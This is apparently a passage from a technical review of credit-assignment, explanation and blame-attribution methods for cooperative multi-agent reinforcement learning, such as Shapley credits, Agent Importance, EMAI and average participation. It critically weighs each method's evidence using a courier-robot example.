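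Singh and Rosman (2023) found in *The challenge of redundancy on multi-agent value factorisation* that redundancy also hurts training in larger teams. In their StarCraft battle, the team depends on four exploding units, and the other 20 help most by getting out of the way. Teams trained with VDN and QMIX won less often as the number of superfluous units grew. Singh and Rosman's proposed method divides the critic's estimate among the agents using layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique for explaining neural networks. It matched or beat the other methods on all four versions of the map.

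### Shapley credits during training

COMA changes one agent's action at a time, so it can miss what two agents achieve together. Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore change the actions of whole groups. Write $f_{-S}$ for the critic's estimate when default actions replace those of everyone in group S. Agent i's credit is an average over M randomly drawn groups that contain i:

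$$\hat\varphi_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big(f_{-(S_m\setminus\{i\})} - f_{-S_m}\Big)$$

The state, all observations and the actions of agents outside the group stay fixed. The replacement happens only in the critic's input, so the team never has to play with an agent missing.

On a StarCraft map with eight units per side, this method won 90% of games on average, compared with 80% for the best alternative and 3% for COMA. On a map where the enemy had an extra unit, it won 20% and no other method won more than 5%. It did worse than QMIX (60% compared with 90%) on a map where the units mainly had to learn to attack one dangerous enemy first, which requires less teamwork.

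These results show that the credits help agents learn, but not that each credit is accurate. Li and colleagues sample only five groups per agent at each step, out of 128 possible groups in a team of eight. The resulting errors can average out over thousands of training episodes, but a single credit used as an explanation carries its full error. Li and colleagues also use a vector of zeros as the default action, for convenience. If the critic's input marks the chosen action with a 1, as is usual, no real action is all zeros, so the critic has to extrapolate.

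*STAS* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides a return that arrives only at the end of an episode among both time steps and agents. Accurate credits would give an unusually complete explanation, showing which agents mattered and when. But the training objective compares only the sum of the credits with the return, so a good fit doesn't prove that the credit went to the right agent or the right time step.

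### Agent Importance

Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, use difference rewards to measure trained agents instead of training them. Their score, Agent Importance, is the average difference over the T time steps of an evaluation:

$$\text{Importance}_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(r_t - r_t^{-i}\big)$$

Before each step, the program makes one copy of the environment for each agent. In the original, all agents act normally and the team earns reward $r_t$. In copy i, agent i does nothing while the others take the same actions as in the original, and the team earns $r_t^{-i}$. The evaluation then continues from the original.

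This takes one extra step per agent, whereas exact Shapley values need a step for every coalition. Mahjoub and colleagues measured the time per step in seconds:

| Agents | Ordinary step | Agent Importance | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.039 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 0.009 | 0.17 | 8,065 |
| 50 | 0.040 | 1.7 | not measured |

With 20 agents, computing Shapley values for one step takes over two hours, while computing Agent Importance takes a fifth of a second. The time for Agent Importance grows linearly with the number of simulated steps, but each step also takes longer in a bigger environment, so going from 10 to 50 agents multiplies the time by 43. Memory is also a constraint because the program has to hold all the copies. The largest tests had 200 GB available.

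### How well it matches other measures

The experiments use three environments. In Level-Based Foraging, agents can collect food if the levels of the agents next to it add up to at least the food's level. In the Multi-Robot Warehouse, robots earn a reward only when they deliver a requested shelf. SMAClite simulates simplified StarCraft battles and is easy for a program to copy.

The first two environments also record each agent's individual reward, which the agents never see, so the scores can be checked against it. For teams of four trained with VDN, the correlations between Agent Importance, Shapley values and individual rewards were all about 0.98 or higher. In another foraging test, the agents had fixed levels of 1, 2 and 3, and the scores ranked them correctly.

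This close agreement is not very surprising, because the team reward in the warehouse is the sum of what individual robots earn for deliveries. If a robot stands still on the step when it would have delivered, the team loses exactly that robot's reward. Agent Importance therefore reproduces the individual rewards almost by construction. The Shapley values in this comparison also cover only one step at a time, so the experiment doesn't show that Agent Importance matches the whole-episode values of Heuillet and colleagues.

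The courier team shows how much the two can differ. Suppose C opens the door early in a 20-step run, the door stays open, and A delivers on the last step. The reward on the step when C opens the door is 0 whether or not C acts, and by the time the 10 arrives, C's actions no longer affect it. Agent Importance therefore gives C a score of 0 and A a score of 10/20 = 0.5. Removing each robot for the whole episode gives the opposite result. The team loses 10 without C and nothing without A, because B can take A's place. A's score is also too high because a courier that pauses for one step normally delivers one step later.

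### What it helped diagnose

Mahjoub and colleagues used the scores to investigate puzzles from an earlier comparison of training algorithms. One puzzle was that MAA2C beat the usually stronger MAPPO at foraging, with average normalised returns of 0.95 and 0.85. On the task they examined, the importance scores of the MAA2C agents ended up closer together than those of the MAPPO agents. Levels and positions change at random in every episode, so agents that can handle any situation should contribute about equally in the long run. The MAPPO agents may not have learned to handle every situation.

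This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the plots come from a single training run, and unequal scores could be a result of poor play as well as its cause. Mahjoub and colleagues explain that they don't average scores over several runs because agents can swap roles from one run to the next. But they could still average the spread of the scores, which doesn't depend on which agent has which role.

They also compared teams whose agents share one network with teams whose agents each have their own. With separate networks, a few agents dominated, especially under VDN and independent Q-learning, and the team collected less food. This pattern doesn't hold for every algorithm. In the paper's tables, QMIX averaged 0.74 over the seven foraging tasks with separate networks and 0.56 with a shared one.

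Agent Importance measures effects only one step ahead, so it can miss an action's later benefits. In a StarCraft battle with three kinds of unit, the best strategy requires some marines to die early. Under MAPPO, which learned the task well, these marines formed a separate group with low scores, and Mahjoub and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores reflect the agents' roles. But the marines score low because dead units can't earn reward. Even if their sacrifice wins the battle, the survivors get the credit.

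### When removing one agent is enough

Removing one agent for the whole episode avoids the timing problem, but not the redundancy problem that gave each courier a score of 0. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a more extreme example in which three agents give the same perfect answer, worth 14. Each agent has a leave-one-out score of 0 and a Shapley value of 4.67.

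Looking only one step ahead makes the problem less common but doesn't remove it. It still affects agents that do the same job on the same step, such as two foragers picking up food that either could collect alone. In one SMAClite battle, the rankings by Agent Importance and Shapley value matched nearly 100% of the time for three of the five units, but only 90% for the other two, which were the same type. Mahjoub and colleagues suspect that removing agents only from the full team causes errors when agents are closely related.

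Leave-one-out is enough for predicting the effect of a single breakdown, or when the agents don't interact, because it then equals the Shapley value. A developer can partly check for interaction by removing agents in pairs. If the loss from removing two agents together is greater than the sum of their separate losses, each can compensate for the other's absence. For the couriers, the separate losses are 0 and 0, but the joint loss is 10. With ten agents, this check requires evaluating 56 teams instead of 1,024. It can miss interactions among larger groups. With three interchangeable couriers, for example, removing any two would cause no loss.

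### Why one number can't describe an agent

In *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) start with the properties that a contribution should have and derive the formula from them. As before, v(S) is the value of group S, and the empty group has a value of 0.

First they suppose that each agent has one fixed number, and that the numbers of any group's members add up to that group's value. They prove that such numbers exist only if

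$$v(S) + v(S\cup\{i,j\}) = v(S\cup\{i\}) + v(S\cup\{j\})$$

for every pair of agents i and j and every group S without them. This means that what j adds must not depend on whether i is there. Two agents that are worth 0 separately and 1 together already break this condition, because their numbers would have to be 0 and 0 but add up to 1.

Ben-Gal and Tong then let an agent's contribution depend on who is already present. They require only that the contributions add up to the group's value whenever its members join one at a time, in any order. This leaves exactly one possibility:

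$$\Delta_{i\mid S} = v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)$$

Robot A contributes 0 to an empty building, 10 when only C is there, and 0 when both B and C are there. Leave-one-out gives only the last of these numbers, and the Shapley value averages them all. Neither is wrong, but each omits information in the full list of contributions. But that list is too long to be a practical explanation, with 12 entries for three agents and 5,120 for ten.

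The proof rules out numbers that add up correctly for every possible group. Shapley values only have to add up for the full team, so we can still use them to divide tonight's result among tonight's robots.

The derivation also doesn't specify what v means, so we still have to choose a stand-in for an omitted agent. Under what Ben-Gal and Tong call retention, the omitted agent keeps following its current policy, and the result is averaged over its possible actions. Under removal, the system runs without the agent. For a robot C that always opens the door, retention gives a leave-one-out contribution of 0, for the same reason that COMA does, while removal gives 10.

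### Do training credits explain the finished team?

Training credits require no extra computation, and the learner really used them, so they are the right place to look when a developer wants to know why an agent became lazy. Li and colleagues also say that explicitly calculated credits are interpretable and can reduce users' suspicion of the trained agents, but they didn't test this on users. The case for training credits is strongest in VDN, because each agent still uses its $Q_i$ to choose actions after training. Comparing two of robot A's values therefore shows faithfully which action A prefers, but comparing A's values with B's doesn't show which robot matters more, since a constant can be moved from one robot's values to the other's without changing their sum.

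Mahjoub and colleagues object that such credits are specific to one training algorithm, so they are hard to use with another. Developers may also have discarded part of the calculation, such as QMIX's mixing network, which is unnecessary once training ends. In Ruggeri and colleagues' predator test, the learned credits were barely better than random numbers.

Ben-Gal and Tong raise a more basic objection. They prove that subtracting a baseline from the team reward leaves an agent's average update unchanged, provided the baseline carries no information about that agent's own output. Many different credits therefore give the agent the same average update and differ only in how noisy they are. An inaccurate critic can still train the agent correctly, but any contribution calculated from that critic will include its error. So good training results are not evidence that the credits measure contributions.

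In their experiments with language models, several models answer a maths problem, a router picks one answer, and only that answer earns a reward. Using an unbiased estimate of each model's removal contribution made the updates about 1.9 times as noisy as using the shared reward early in training, and 15 times as noisy later. Dropping one correction from the estimate reduced the noise to 0.66 times that of the shared reward early in training and 0.80 times later. The resulting signal still trains the models in the right direction on average, but it is no longer an unbiased estimate of their contributions.

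A measure of contribution can still be a useful training signal. In teams of nine models, with a router that picked at random, models that learned from estimated removal contributions beat those that learned from the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. With three models, there was no clear difference. But a signal's success in training doesn't show that it accurately explains an agent's contribution, which can only be determined by running the finished team without that agent.

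## Which agent matters at which moment: learned masking of team members

A score for a whole run can't show when an agent mattered. The team needs Robot C only until the door is open. An operator who wants to know which robot to watch right now needs a separate score for each agent at each time step. Chen and colleagues calculate such scores with a method called EMAI, which needs a simulator that returns the team's reward but only black-box access to the agents.

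Chen and colleagues train a second set of networks to learn which actions matter. Testing this directly would mean randomising one agent's action at one step, playing on to the end, and repeating this often enough to average out luck. With 27 agents, 100 steps and 20 repetitions, explaining a single episode would take 54,000 runs.

### A masking partner for every agent

EMAI extends StateMask, which learns when a single agent can act at random without changing its return. In EMAI, each agent i has a partner that receives the same observation and outputs $a^m_i$, which is 1 if a random action should replace the agent's own and 0 otherwise. The team's own policies π stay fixed. The objective is also the same as StateMask's, but for the whole team: the partners' policies $\pi^\theta$ should minimise $|J(\pi) - J(\pi^\theta)|$, the change in the team's expected return J. To encourage masking,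 the partners earn a bonus at each step for every agent they mask:

$$R^m(a^m_t) = \beta \sum_{i=1}^{n} a^m_{t,i}$$

The bonus is β for each agent masked on a step, so with β = 0.1, masking five agents on one step earns 0.5. An agent gets a higher importance score in situations where its partner is less likely to mask it. The scores depend partly on β, because a larger bonus makes it worthwhile to mask agents whose actions matter a little.

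### Why the partners learn together

The partners are trained jointly, so some runs mask both couriers and the partners' reward reflects the resulting loss. Training each partner separately while the other agents act normally would be simpler, but in the building without a door, A's partner could then mask A for the whole run because B would still deliver the parcel, and B's partner could do the same to B. Both couriers would seem unimportant, as they do under leave-one-out. Chen and colleagues also want to capture delayed effects, such as a door that opens long before the delivery.

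Choosing jointly is hard in a large team because 27 partners have over 134 million combinations of choices at every step. EMAI therefore uses value decomposition, as QMIX does. Each partner learns one value for masking its agent and one for leaving it unmasked, and picks the option with the higher value. A mixing network combines the partners' values into a team value $Q_{tot}$.

Redundant agents remain a problem. Suppose that masking a courier for the whole run earns a bonus of 1. The team's reward plus the bonus is then:

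| | B not masked | B masked |
|---|---|---|
| A not masked | 10 | 11 |
| A masked | 11 | 2 |

Masking A helps only if B is not masked, and a QMIX-style network can't represent this dependence exactly. The partners might leave both couriers unmasked, which would make both look essential. Or they might mask only one, which would make that courier look useless and the other essential, although the two are interchangeable. Chen and colleagues note that other decomposition methods could replace this one, but even with a perfect method, the choice between A and B would be arbitrary.

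The training formula raises further doubts. Its first part is the usual Q-learning error, with the bonus added to the team's reward. Its second part should keep the return unchanged:

$$\mathcal{L}_d = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(J(\pi) - \sum_t \gamma^t\big(Q_{tot}(o_t,a^m_t) - R^m(a^m_t)\big)\Big)^2\Big]$$

As printed, the two parts conflict. $Q_{tot}$ already estimates all the reward still to come, so summing it over the time steps counts the same reward repeatedly. In the four-cell corridor without masking, the Q-values are 8.1, 9 and 10. Their discounted sum is 24.3, three times the return of 8.1 that it should equal. The first part also favours a higher return rather than an unchanged one, so it rewards masking an agent whose own action is worse than a random one. A serious mistake could then look unimportant, as it could with the simplified mask in *RICE*. The experiments are therefore better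 evidence for EMAI than its derivation is.

### Fidelity on seven tasks

To test fidelity, Chen and colleagues randomise the action of whichever agent ranks as most important at each step. They divide the resulting change in reward by the change from randomising an agent picked at random:

$$RRD = \frac{|R_e - R_o|}{|R_r - R_o|}$$

Here $R_o$ is the original episode reward, $R_e$ is the reward when the agents picked by the explanation act randomly, and $R_r$ is the reward when randomly picked agents do so instead. If $R_o = 20$, $R_e = 12$ and $R_r = 16$, the ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 means the explanation is no better than picking agents at random.

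The EMAI paper compares its method with three others. StateMask was trained separately for each agent. A value-based method uses the values each agent learned in training, and a gradient-based method uses the gradients of the agents' action probabilities. The value-based and gradient-based methods both need access to the agents' networks.

| Task | StateMask | Value-based | Gradient-based | EMAI |
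|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, nine mixed units | 2.45 | 2.87 | 2.66 | 4.34 |
| StarCraft, 27 against 30 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.60 |
| StarCraft, eight against eight | 1.14 | 1.49 | 1.24 | 1.86 |
| Football, counter-attack | 1.20 | 1.19 | 1.09 | 1.34 |
| Football, three against one and a keeper | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| Navigation | 2.12 | 2.39 | 2.14 | 2.83 |
| Navigation with communication | 2.86 | 2.25 | 2.21 | 3.63 |

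EMAI had the highest ratio in every task. Its lead was small in football, where its picks changed the reward only 22% to 34% more than random ones. In the largest battle, two of the other methods did worse than random picks.

This test favours EMAI because it randomises actions, as EMAI's training did. StateMask's own fidelity test likewise favours StateMask. StateMask trained with the same intervention, but on one agent at a time, and the other two methods did not train with it. A high ratio is good evidence that the training worked, but weaker evidence that the ranking would hold for other failures, such as a robot that stops in a doorway.

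A method may also score higher on the ratio by picking the same agent repeatedly. The standard version of the communication task has only two agents, so a random pick is right half the time. If the losses from single steps added up, no method could score above 2. All four did, which suggests that random actions do more damage when one agent takes them for many steps in a row than when the agents alternate. A method that always named the same agent would also benefit from this.

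Chen and colleagues don't test such a fixed choice, and they don't compare EMAI with Shapley values or Agent Importance, either of which could supply one. It is therefore unclear how much EMAI gains from scoring every step separately, its main advance over those methods. The test also considers only the top-ranked agent. If A and C must both act correctly at some step, a method that ranks C first and A last can still get a perfect score.

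### Attacks and repairs

The attack experiment depends less on the training because it uses a different disturbance. At each step, Chen and colleagues add noise to the top-ranked agent's observation, and the agent then chooses its own action.

They also use the rankings for repairs. They record what the top-ranked agents observed and did in high-reward episodes. In a new episode, they search these records for an observation similar to that of the current top-ranked agent. If they find one and the recorded action differs from the agent's choice, they substitute the recorded action. The table shows the average change in team reward over 500 episodes. "Best other" is the largest effect any of the other three methods achieved.

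| Task | Attack: EMAI | Attack: best other | Repair: EMAI | Repair: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, nine mixed units | −0.68 | −0.25 | +0.75 | +0.37 |
| StarCraft, 27 against 30 | −1.41 | −0.48 | +1.11 | +0.90 |
| StarCraft, eight against eight | −1.43 | −0.53 | +0.92 | +0.71 |
| Football, counter-attack | −4.45 | −3.45 | +1.44 | +0.07 |
| Football, three against one and a keeper | −2.30 | −1.89 | +0.33 | +0.03 |
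| Navigation | −23.57 | −18.14 | +12.57 | +10.56 |
| Navigation with communication | −7.18 | −6.24 | +0.72 | +0.24 |

The attacks are the best evidence for EMAI. In the StarCraft battles, they did more than two and a half times as much damage as the next best method's attacks.

The repairs are harder to interpret. In the counter-attack task, the choice of agent seems to have been decisive, since EMAI's repairs raised the reward by 1.44 while those based on the value-based method lowered it by 0.63. But in the largest battle, repairs based on StateMask's picks gained 0.89, compared with 1.11 for EMAI, even though StateMask's picks had been worse than random in the fidelity test. Copying actions from successful episodes probably helps whichever agent receives them. Repairing randomly chosen agents would have shown how much, but Chen and colleagues don't report this comparison. They also list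 the changes in reward without the original rewards, so a reader can't tell whether a gain of 1.11 is large.

### Marked replays and a survey

Chen and colleagues also marked the most important agents in replays. In the battle of 27 against 30, EMAI picked out units on the flanks, which spread out early to half-encircle the larger enemy force. A viewer who followed only the exchange of fire could easily miss this. In football, EMAI marked the player running with the ball, then the one who received the pass and passed it on, and then the scorer. Here, always marking the player nearest the ball might have worked about as well.

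Chen and colleagues then showed marked replays to 36 people and asked which method's explanation matched their intuition and helped them understand the team. Of these, 27 (75%) said EMAI's explanations were closer to their intuition, and 21 (58%) believed EMAI helped find flaws in a strategy. The researchers conclude that EMAI is better than all the other methods for understanding policies.

The survey doesn't support such a strong conclusion. An explanation can match people's intuition by confirming what they already believed, and a correct explanation that contradicted their beliefs would lose votes. Chen and colleagues describe the flanking strategy as less intuitive. The 58% gave an opinion about finding flaws, but the survey doesn't report whether anyone found one.

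Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such answers show users' opinions but not whether an explanation works for its purpose, and that they can depend on how the questions are worded and who takes part. They recommend measuring what people can do with an explanation, such as predicting an agent's next action, picking its goal from a list, or identifying a change in the situation that would make it act differently. But the next action may be easy to guess, and predicting it shows little about whether someone understands a plan that takes hundreds of steps.

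A similar test for EMAI would show people a new replay, pause it, and ask which agent's failure at that moment would hurt the team most. The simulator could supply the correct answer. If people who had studied EMAI's markings did better than people who had watched unmarked replays, this would be evidence that the first group had learned something about the team.

### Testing with a planted fault

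None of EMAI's experiments compares the scores with a known correct answer. In *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) make such a comparison for the related question of which agent failed first. They force one agent to take bad actions, so the correct answer is known, and check whether their method identifies that agent.

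The first agent to show signs of a fault may not be its source, because if agent A swerves slightly, agent B may react much more visibly. The method therefore has two stages. The first changes each agent's observation slightly and measures how far the policy's confidence in its chosen action departs from a straight-line prediction. It flags an agent if this departure is unusually large compared with runs without a fault. The second stage uses the critic's derivatives to estimate how strongly each teammate's actions affect the flagged agent, and whether the effect accelerates as those actions deviate further. It then follows the strongest accelerating influence back from agent to agent.

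In one navigation run with five agents, the attack hit agent 3 from step 5 to step 8. The first stage flagged agent 1 at step 7, but the second stage traced the problem back to agent 3. Across six combinations of task and training algorithm, the first stage alone was right in 84.0% to 99.1% of cases, and the two stages together in 88.2% to 99.4%. Tracing worked worst in one of the five-agent settings, where it corrected only 40.1% of the cases in which the first stage flagged an affected teammate. The method assumes that each failure has a single source, and it needs the policies' gradients and a critic, so it doesn't work on black-box agents.

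Shefin and colleagues also tested whether their influence scores identify dangerous moments. They attacked the same agent in the same way at two moments, one with high, accelerating influence and one with low influence. The high-influence attack made the affected teammate's policy unstable for longer in 54.5% to 82.4% of the pairs, depending on the setting. But it reduced the reward more in only 47.7% to 62.3% of them, where chance would give 50%. Shefin and colleagues take this as evidence that their measure reveals weaknesses that don't show up in the reward. It also means that their scores are a poor guide to which moments matter for the team's result, which EMAI's scores are meant to identify.

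### Credit for influencing teammates

The scores that Selmonaj and colleagues derive from teammates' certainty, called Intended Cooperation Values, need no reward signal at all. For a group C of teammates in state s, the measure of certainty is

$$\nu_p(C,s) = \sum_{j\in C}\big(\log|\mathcal{A}_j| - H(\pi_j(\cdot\mid s))\big)$$

H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of teammate j's action probabilities, and $\log|\mathcal{A}_j|$ is the highest entropy possible with $|\mathcal{A}_j|$ actions. A teammate adds 0 when all its actions are equally likely and the maximum when it is certain to take one particular action.

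The agents act simultaneously, but the method processes their actions in an order σ. If agent i's action changes the state from $s_{t,k-1}$ to $s_{t,k}$, and $C_\sigma^i$ contains the agents that come later in the order, the score over T steps is

$$\Phi_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\ \underset{\sigma}{\text{average}}\Big[\nu_p(C_\sigma^i,s_{t,k}) - \nu_p(C_\sigma^i,s_{t,k-1})\Big]$$

The average covers all orders in which i is not last. With three robots, C is not last in four orders, and A comes after C in three of them. If C opens the door and only A's uncertainty falls, by the 0.53 bits of the earlier example, C's score for this step is ¾ × 0.53 = 0.40. The name includes the word "intended" because A has already chosen its action, so the score reflects what A would prefer once the door is open, not what it does on this step.

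The version for shared preferences compares how agent i and a teammate would each act in the teammate's position, and how each would act in agent i's position. Each comparison gives 1 if their action probabilities are identical and 0 if they don't overlap.

Selmonaj and colleagues compared the scores with the agents' value functions in three games. In a foraging task, all the agents had to surround the same apple and load it at the same time. When one agent moved to the cell below the apple, its teammates became more certain about where to go, and the estimated value rose for every agent. On average over 500 episodes, agents that made their teammates more certain also tended to raise their value.

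In a game of tag, the link between certainty and value depended on an agent's role. For prey, it was mostly positive. But when predators came close, prey became more certain about what to do, presumably because they had to flee, while their value fell. Predators also seemed to do better when they were less certain about what to do. A positive score can therefore mean either that an agent has helped a teammate or that it has cornered an opponent.

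The third test used a strong football team trained with the TiZero algorithm. In one match, the ball player's teammates made it more decisive just before it scored. But over 50 matches, neither teammates nor opponents had a noticeable average effect on the ball player's certainty or value. Selmonaj and colleagues attribute this to robust play, but positive and negative effects may also have cancelled out.

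The evidence for these scores is less direct than the evidence for EMAI. Selmonaj and colleagues mostly compare curves and bars by eye, and they don't disable the highest-scoring agents to see whether the team performs worse. Rescaling also makes the effects look large in their charts. The largest average effects before rescaling were only 0.04 to 0.08 on normalised scales.

The two methods would often credit different agents. If A makes the delivery on the last step, the team loses the reward when EMAI randomises A's action, so EMAI should rank A highly. Under Selmonaj and colleagues' method, A gets no credit for the delivery unless it changes what a teammate would do, while C could get credit for opening the door even if the parcel never arrives. Their method suits tasks with no clear measure of success. It can also work from recorded states without running new episodes, but then it has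 to reconstruct the states between actions by updating one agent's part of the state at a time. The door doesn't belong to any robot's part of the state, so someone has to decide whose action changed it.

### Masks that train with the policy

EMAI explains a team that has finished training, whereas *MAGIC-MASK* trains a mask for each agent alongside its policy. The agents also share a store of critical states, and every 50 steps the system sends the highest-scoring ones to all of them. Each agent then explores other states instead of retesting the same ones. Because the masks are learned during training, the method can't explain a team that somebody else has trained.

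On the football task with three attackers, randomising actions at the critical moments lowered the reward by 3.25 with MAGIC-MASK and by 2.00 with EMAI. But MAGIC-MASK also trains the policy, and a better team has more reward to lose, so the larger drop doesn't show that it finds critical moments more accurately. The average reward of 22.5 in Pong is puzzling, because a player can win a standard game by at most 21 points. Each of the four older methods also has exactly the same policy stability score in all four main test environments, which is unlikely for tasks as different as Connect 4 and motorway driving.

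In Pong, each agent plays in its own copy of the game, so the agents share experience but have no joint result to divide. Even in settings where agents form a team, the masks identify critical moments for each agent separately. The training formula pulls every agent's average mask output towards a threshold of 0.5, which makes it hard to tell from the masks whether one agent matters more than another.

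## Blame for a team's shortfall: rules for dividing responsibility

Suppose robot C never opens the door, courier A waits in front of it with the parcel, and the team earns nothing. If absent robots do nothing, every smaller team also earns nothing, so each robot's Shapley value is 0 and the values don't show that C is at fault. Finding the fault requires comparing the team with a better team rather than a smaller one.

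*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) contrasts its blame scores, which divide the gap between what a team achieved and what it could have achieved, with contribution scores, which divide what the team achieved.

### A game of improvements

Let J(π) be the team's expected return under joint policy π, $\pi^b$ the policies that the agents actually follow, and $\pi^*$ the best joint policy. The shortfall is

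$$\Delta = J(\pi^*) - J(\pi^b)$$

For a group S, the members switch to the best policies they can find together while all other agents carry on as before. The gain is

$$\Delta_S = \max_{\pi_S} J(\pi_S,\pi^b_{-S}) - J(\pi^b)$$

In the example, any group that includes C could raise the return to 10, and no other group could raise it at all, so C bears all the blame. If the couriers also stay in their corner, the gain is 10 for any group that includes C and at least one courier, and 0 for all other groups. These are the same numbers as in the original courier game.

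Under this definition, agents in S get the best available policy and agents outside S keep their own. This settles what to substitute for an agent, a choice that could change contribution scores a great deal. But the method requires finding the best policy for every group, which takes a model of the environment, and the paper's two test environments have only 64 and 66 states. The paper's agents also see the full state, so applying the rules unchanged to a courier that can't see the door would mean judging it against one that can.

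### What to ask of a blame rule

A blame rule gives each agent a score of zero or more. Triantafyllou and colleagues consider seven properties for cases where the agents' policies are known:

- Validity: the total blame is at most Δ.
- Efficiency: the total blame is exactly Δ.
- Rationality: no group's total blame exceeds the gain that the group could have made by itself.
- Symmetry: two agents get equal blame if swapping one for the other never changes a group's gain.
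- Invariance: an agent gets no blame if adding it to a group never changes the group's gain.
- Contribution monotonicity: an agent's blame depends only on what it adds to each group's gain, and doesn't fall when those amounts rise.
- Performance monotonicity: if an agent switches to a policy that gives the team an equal or higher return, and the others don't change, its blame doesn't rise.

Performance monotonicity is new in this paper. Without it, an agent that wants to avoid blame may have a reason to perform worse.

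Among the five rules the paper compares, max-efficient rationality assigns as much total blame as it can without violating rationality. Marginal contribution, a counterpart of leave-one-out, sets each agent's blame to the gain it could have made alone. The Shapley value averages what an agent adds to the gain over all orders in which agents could join the group, while the Banzhaf index averages it over all groups, weighted equally.

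Average participation is the paper's own proposal. It calls an agent pivotal if adding it changes the gain of at least one group. Each group's gain is then divided equally among the group's pivotal agents, and the shares are averaged over all $2^n-1$ non-empty groups. With p(S) for the number of pivotal agents in S, a pivotal agent's blame is

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^n-1}\sum_{S \ni i}\frac{\Delta_S}{p(S)}$$

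and all other agents get 0. If all three robots stay idle, the rules give these scores:

| Rule | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-efficient rationality | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Marginal contribution | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1.67 | 1.67 | 6.67 | 10 |
| Banzhaf index | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| Average participation | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.90 | 4.29 |

No robot could have improved the outcome alone, so the top two rules assign no blame for the team's shortfall of 10. The Banzhaf index assigns more than 10 in total, and average participation assigns less than 5.

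| Property | Max-efficient rationality | Marginal contribution | Shapley value | Banzhaf index | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Efficiency | no | no | yes | no | weaker form |
| Rationality | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Symmetry | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Invariance | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Contribution monotonicity | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
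| Performance monotonicity | no | yes | no | no | weaker form |

Max-efficient rationality does not satisfy symmetry because several divisions of blame can reach its maximum. If either of two agents could have made up the shortfall alone, the rule may put all the blame on one of them.

The weaker form of efficiency requires the total blame to equal the average gain over all groups. The weaker form of performance monotonicity applies only if the agent's policy change leaves the same agents pivotal. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that average participation is the only rule that combines this weaker efficiency with symmetry, invariance and two further monotonicity conditions. Those two conditions are technical and much less intuitive than Shapley's, so this uniqueness result is a weaker argument for the rule.

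### How a better action can bring more blame

No rule can satisfy efficiency, symmetry, invariance and performance monotonicity together. The proof in the appendix of *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* needs only two agents who act once, with these rewards:

| | Agent 2 takes 0 | Agent 2 takes 1 | Agent 2 takes 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 takes 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |
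| Agent 1 takes 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Agent 1 takes 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |

Suppose both agents take action 0. They earn 0 but could have earned 2. Either agent could have gained the 2 alone by taking action 2, so symmetry requires equal blame. Efficiency requires the blame to total 2, so each agent gets 1.

If agent 1 takes action 1 instead, the team earns 0.9 and the shortfall falls to 1.1. Agent 2 can no longer improve the result, because every reward in that row is 0.9. It therefore gets no blame under invariance, and agent 1 gets all 1.1 under efficiency. Agent 1 has improved the team's result, yet its blame has risen from 1 to 1.1, which violates performance monotonicity.

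| Rule | Both take 0: agents 1 and 2 | Agent 1 takes 1: agents 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Max-efficient rationality | any split of 2 | 1.1 and 0 |
| Marginal contribution | 2 and 2 | 1.1 and 0 |
| Shapley value, Banzhaf index | 1 and 1 | 1.1 and 0 |
| Average participation | 1 and 1 | 0.73 and 0 |

Marginal contribution gives agent 1 the right incentive, but only by assigning 4 points of blame for a shortfall of 2. Average participation also lowers agent 1's blame here, but it can't guarantee this because agent 2 stops being pivotal. If the 0.9s in the table were 0.3s, taking the better action would raise agent 1's blame from 1 to 1.13.

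The Shapley result is a defensible account of what happened, since agent 1's second choice made it impossible for agent 2 to help. But a manager who penalised agents by their Shapley blame would encourage agent 1 to leave the team with nothing.

### The rules in simulation

In the paper's first experiment, one agent steers across a grid with dangerous cells, and a second agent can override its moves, with a penalty of 0.05 for each override. The first agent makes the best move with probability 0.4 and otherwise follows a policy that sometimes underestimates the dangers. Triantafyllou and colleagues varied the value that the second agent assumes for this probability when planning its overrides.

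The team does best when the second agent's assumption is correct, at 0.4, so a rule that encourages good performance should blame that agent least at that value. Marginal contribution and average participation did so, but under the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, the second agent could have reduced its blame by planning with a wrong belief. Max-efficient rationality matched marginal contribution, although the researchers had resolved its ties by always giving the second agent the most blame.

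The next experiment tested coordination. Four agents repeatedly choose between two levels of a graph, and the team earns 1 per step if enough of them choose the lower level and loses 1 otherwise. All four always choose the upper level. The agents have weights of 1 to 4, and the weights on the lower level have to reach 1, 7, 9 or 10, which takes at least one, two, three or four agents. These settings imply the following totals, as percentages of the shortfall:

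| Agents needed | Max-efficient rationality | Marginal contribution | Shapley value | Banzhaf index | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 400% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 125% | 33% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 13% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 7% |

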